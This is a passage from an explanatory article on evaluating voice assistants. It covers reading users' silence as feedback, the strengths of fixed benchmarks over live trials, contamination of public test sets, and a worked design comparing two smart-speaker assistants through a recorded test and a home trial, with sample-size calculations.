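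Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that 15% of answers disappoint, that 40% of disappointed users say nothing more, and that 90% of satisfied users say nothing more. The probability that a silent user is disappointed is then

(0.15 × 0.40) ÷ (0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.90) ≈ 0.07

Users who stay silent are satisfied 93% of the time. Park and colleagues also found that most people who ignored Alexa's question seemed satisfied. But counting every silence as a success would miss 40% of the disappointed users.

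An assistant could also appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose users learn over several months that rephrasing doesn't help, so 80% of the disappointed ones now say nothing. The share of requests followed by a visible sign of disappointment falls from 9% to 3%, although the answers are as bad as before.

A company can reduce the ambiguity by checking whether the person asks again that evening or stops asking about opening hours. The right check depends on the task. Park and colleagues mention 30 seconds of playback as a common sign of satisfaction with music, and suggest that a booking might count as successful if the user doesn't cancel it within about five minutes. Asking a random sample of silent users would be even better.

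Outsiders can rarely verify any of this. Amazon's confidentiality rules prevented Park and colleagues from revealing exactly which contextual information their models used. Independent researchers mostly depend on users who share their own histories, as in the smart-speaker study that Mozilla summarised. The paper by Park and colleagues also predates assistants built on large language models, whose longer replies may change what it means when a user interrupts.

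### Why fixed benchmarks are still useful

A fixed benchmark is much better than live use at detecting small changes, because both versions of an assistant get the same recordings. Suppose an update lowers the score on 2,000 recordings from 95% to 94%, with 30 items newly failing and 10 newly passing. The standard error of the difference is √40 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.3 percentage points, so the drop is probably real. If each version were instead tested on a separate sample of 2,000 live requests, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the same drop could easily be chance.

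The same recordings can also help locate a fault, unlike a rating of 2 out of 5. If an assistant sets the right alarm from a typed request and from clear speech, but not with a dishwasher running, the developer knows to start by checking how it handles background noise.

Benchmarks can also test answers that users can't check themselves, such as whether two medicines are safe together. They are also useful for testing rare requests. In a week, a developer can record 500 ways of asking for an ambulance, whereas a home trial might not produce one such request in a year.

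Apart from the choice of items, the main weakness is that published answers can end up in a model's training data. Ayllon and colleagues tested 11 speech recognisers on VoxPopuli, a public set of recordings. Some recognisers reproduced known mistakes in the official transcripts, and some transcribed words that the researchers had silenced. Developers should therefore keep some recordings private and replace them regularly. Reweighting the items to match users' ratings, as in HUMANS, may also help, but nobody has yet shown a large gain on new systems.

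### An evaluation for a household assistant

A company deciding whether to replace assistant A with assistant B on its smart speakers could combine a fixed test with a trial in people's homes.

| | Fixed test | Home trial |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2,000 recorded requests, each with a fictional household | Whatever people ask for |
| People | 200 speakers, ten requests each | 120 households, three weeks with each assistant |
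| Main measures | Correct actions and facts, delay, cut-offs | Failures, repeated requests, false wake-ups, perceived success, final choice |

For the fixed test, speakers would see pictures of a goal, such as a lamp being turned off, so that they choose their own words. At least 50 would have second-language accents and 20 would stutter. The mix of requests would be based on smart-speaker histories that users have agreed to share, with extra requests about medication and emergencies. The fictional households would include two contacts called Anna and a lamp switched off at the wall. The company would play each recording through a loudspeaker two metres from the device, once in a quiet room and once with a dishwasher running.

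Software would check timers, calls and lamps. An AI judge would compare factual answers with an answer key. People would also grade 200 of those answers, and would do this again whenever the judge changes.

In the home trial, half the households would start with A and half with B. The comparison would use only the last two weeks with each assistant, to give people time to adjust. After a random 3% of requests, including interrupted ones and those followed by silence, participants would get a phone message with a question about whether the assistant did what the person wanted. Each household would get about six of these questions for each assistant. Every few days, participants would note in a short diary what went wrong and what they had stopped asking for. Everyone in the home would need to agree to the recording and be able to delete it.

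The trial needs this many households because failures cluster in some of them. At ten commands a day, a household gives 140 commands in two weeks. If A succeeds 97% of the time and B 98%, the average household has 4.2 failures with A and 2.8 with B. Suppose the difference varies between households with a standard deviation of 4. With 120 households, the standard error of the average difference is 4 ÷ √120 ≈ 0.37, so a difference of 1.4 is clear. With only 30 households, the standard error is 0.73 and the result is borderline, so a company that wants separate results for second-language speakers should recruit more of their households.

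At the end, each household would choose which assistant to keep. If 72 of the 120 chose B, the 95% confidence interval for B's share would be about 51% to 69%.

The company should report correct actions and perceived success separately, because they can differ widely. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people disagreed with the software about 71% of the conversations it had marked as failures, which they considered successes. They also rated a third of the conversations it had marked as successes as failures or only partly successful. If B did better on the fixed test but most households kept A, the diaries and repeated requests would help the company find out why. B might, for example, set every timer correctly but take ten seconds to confirm each one.
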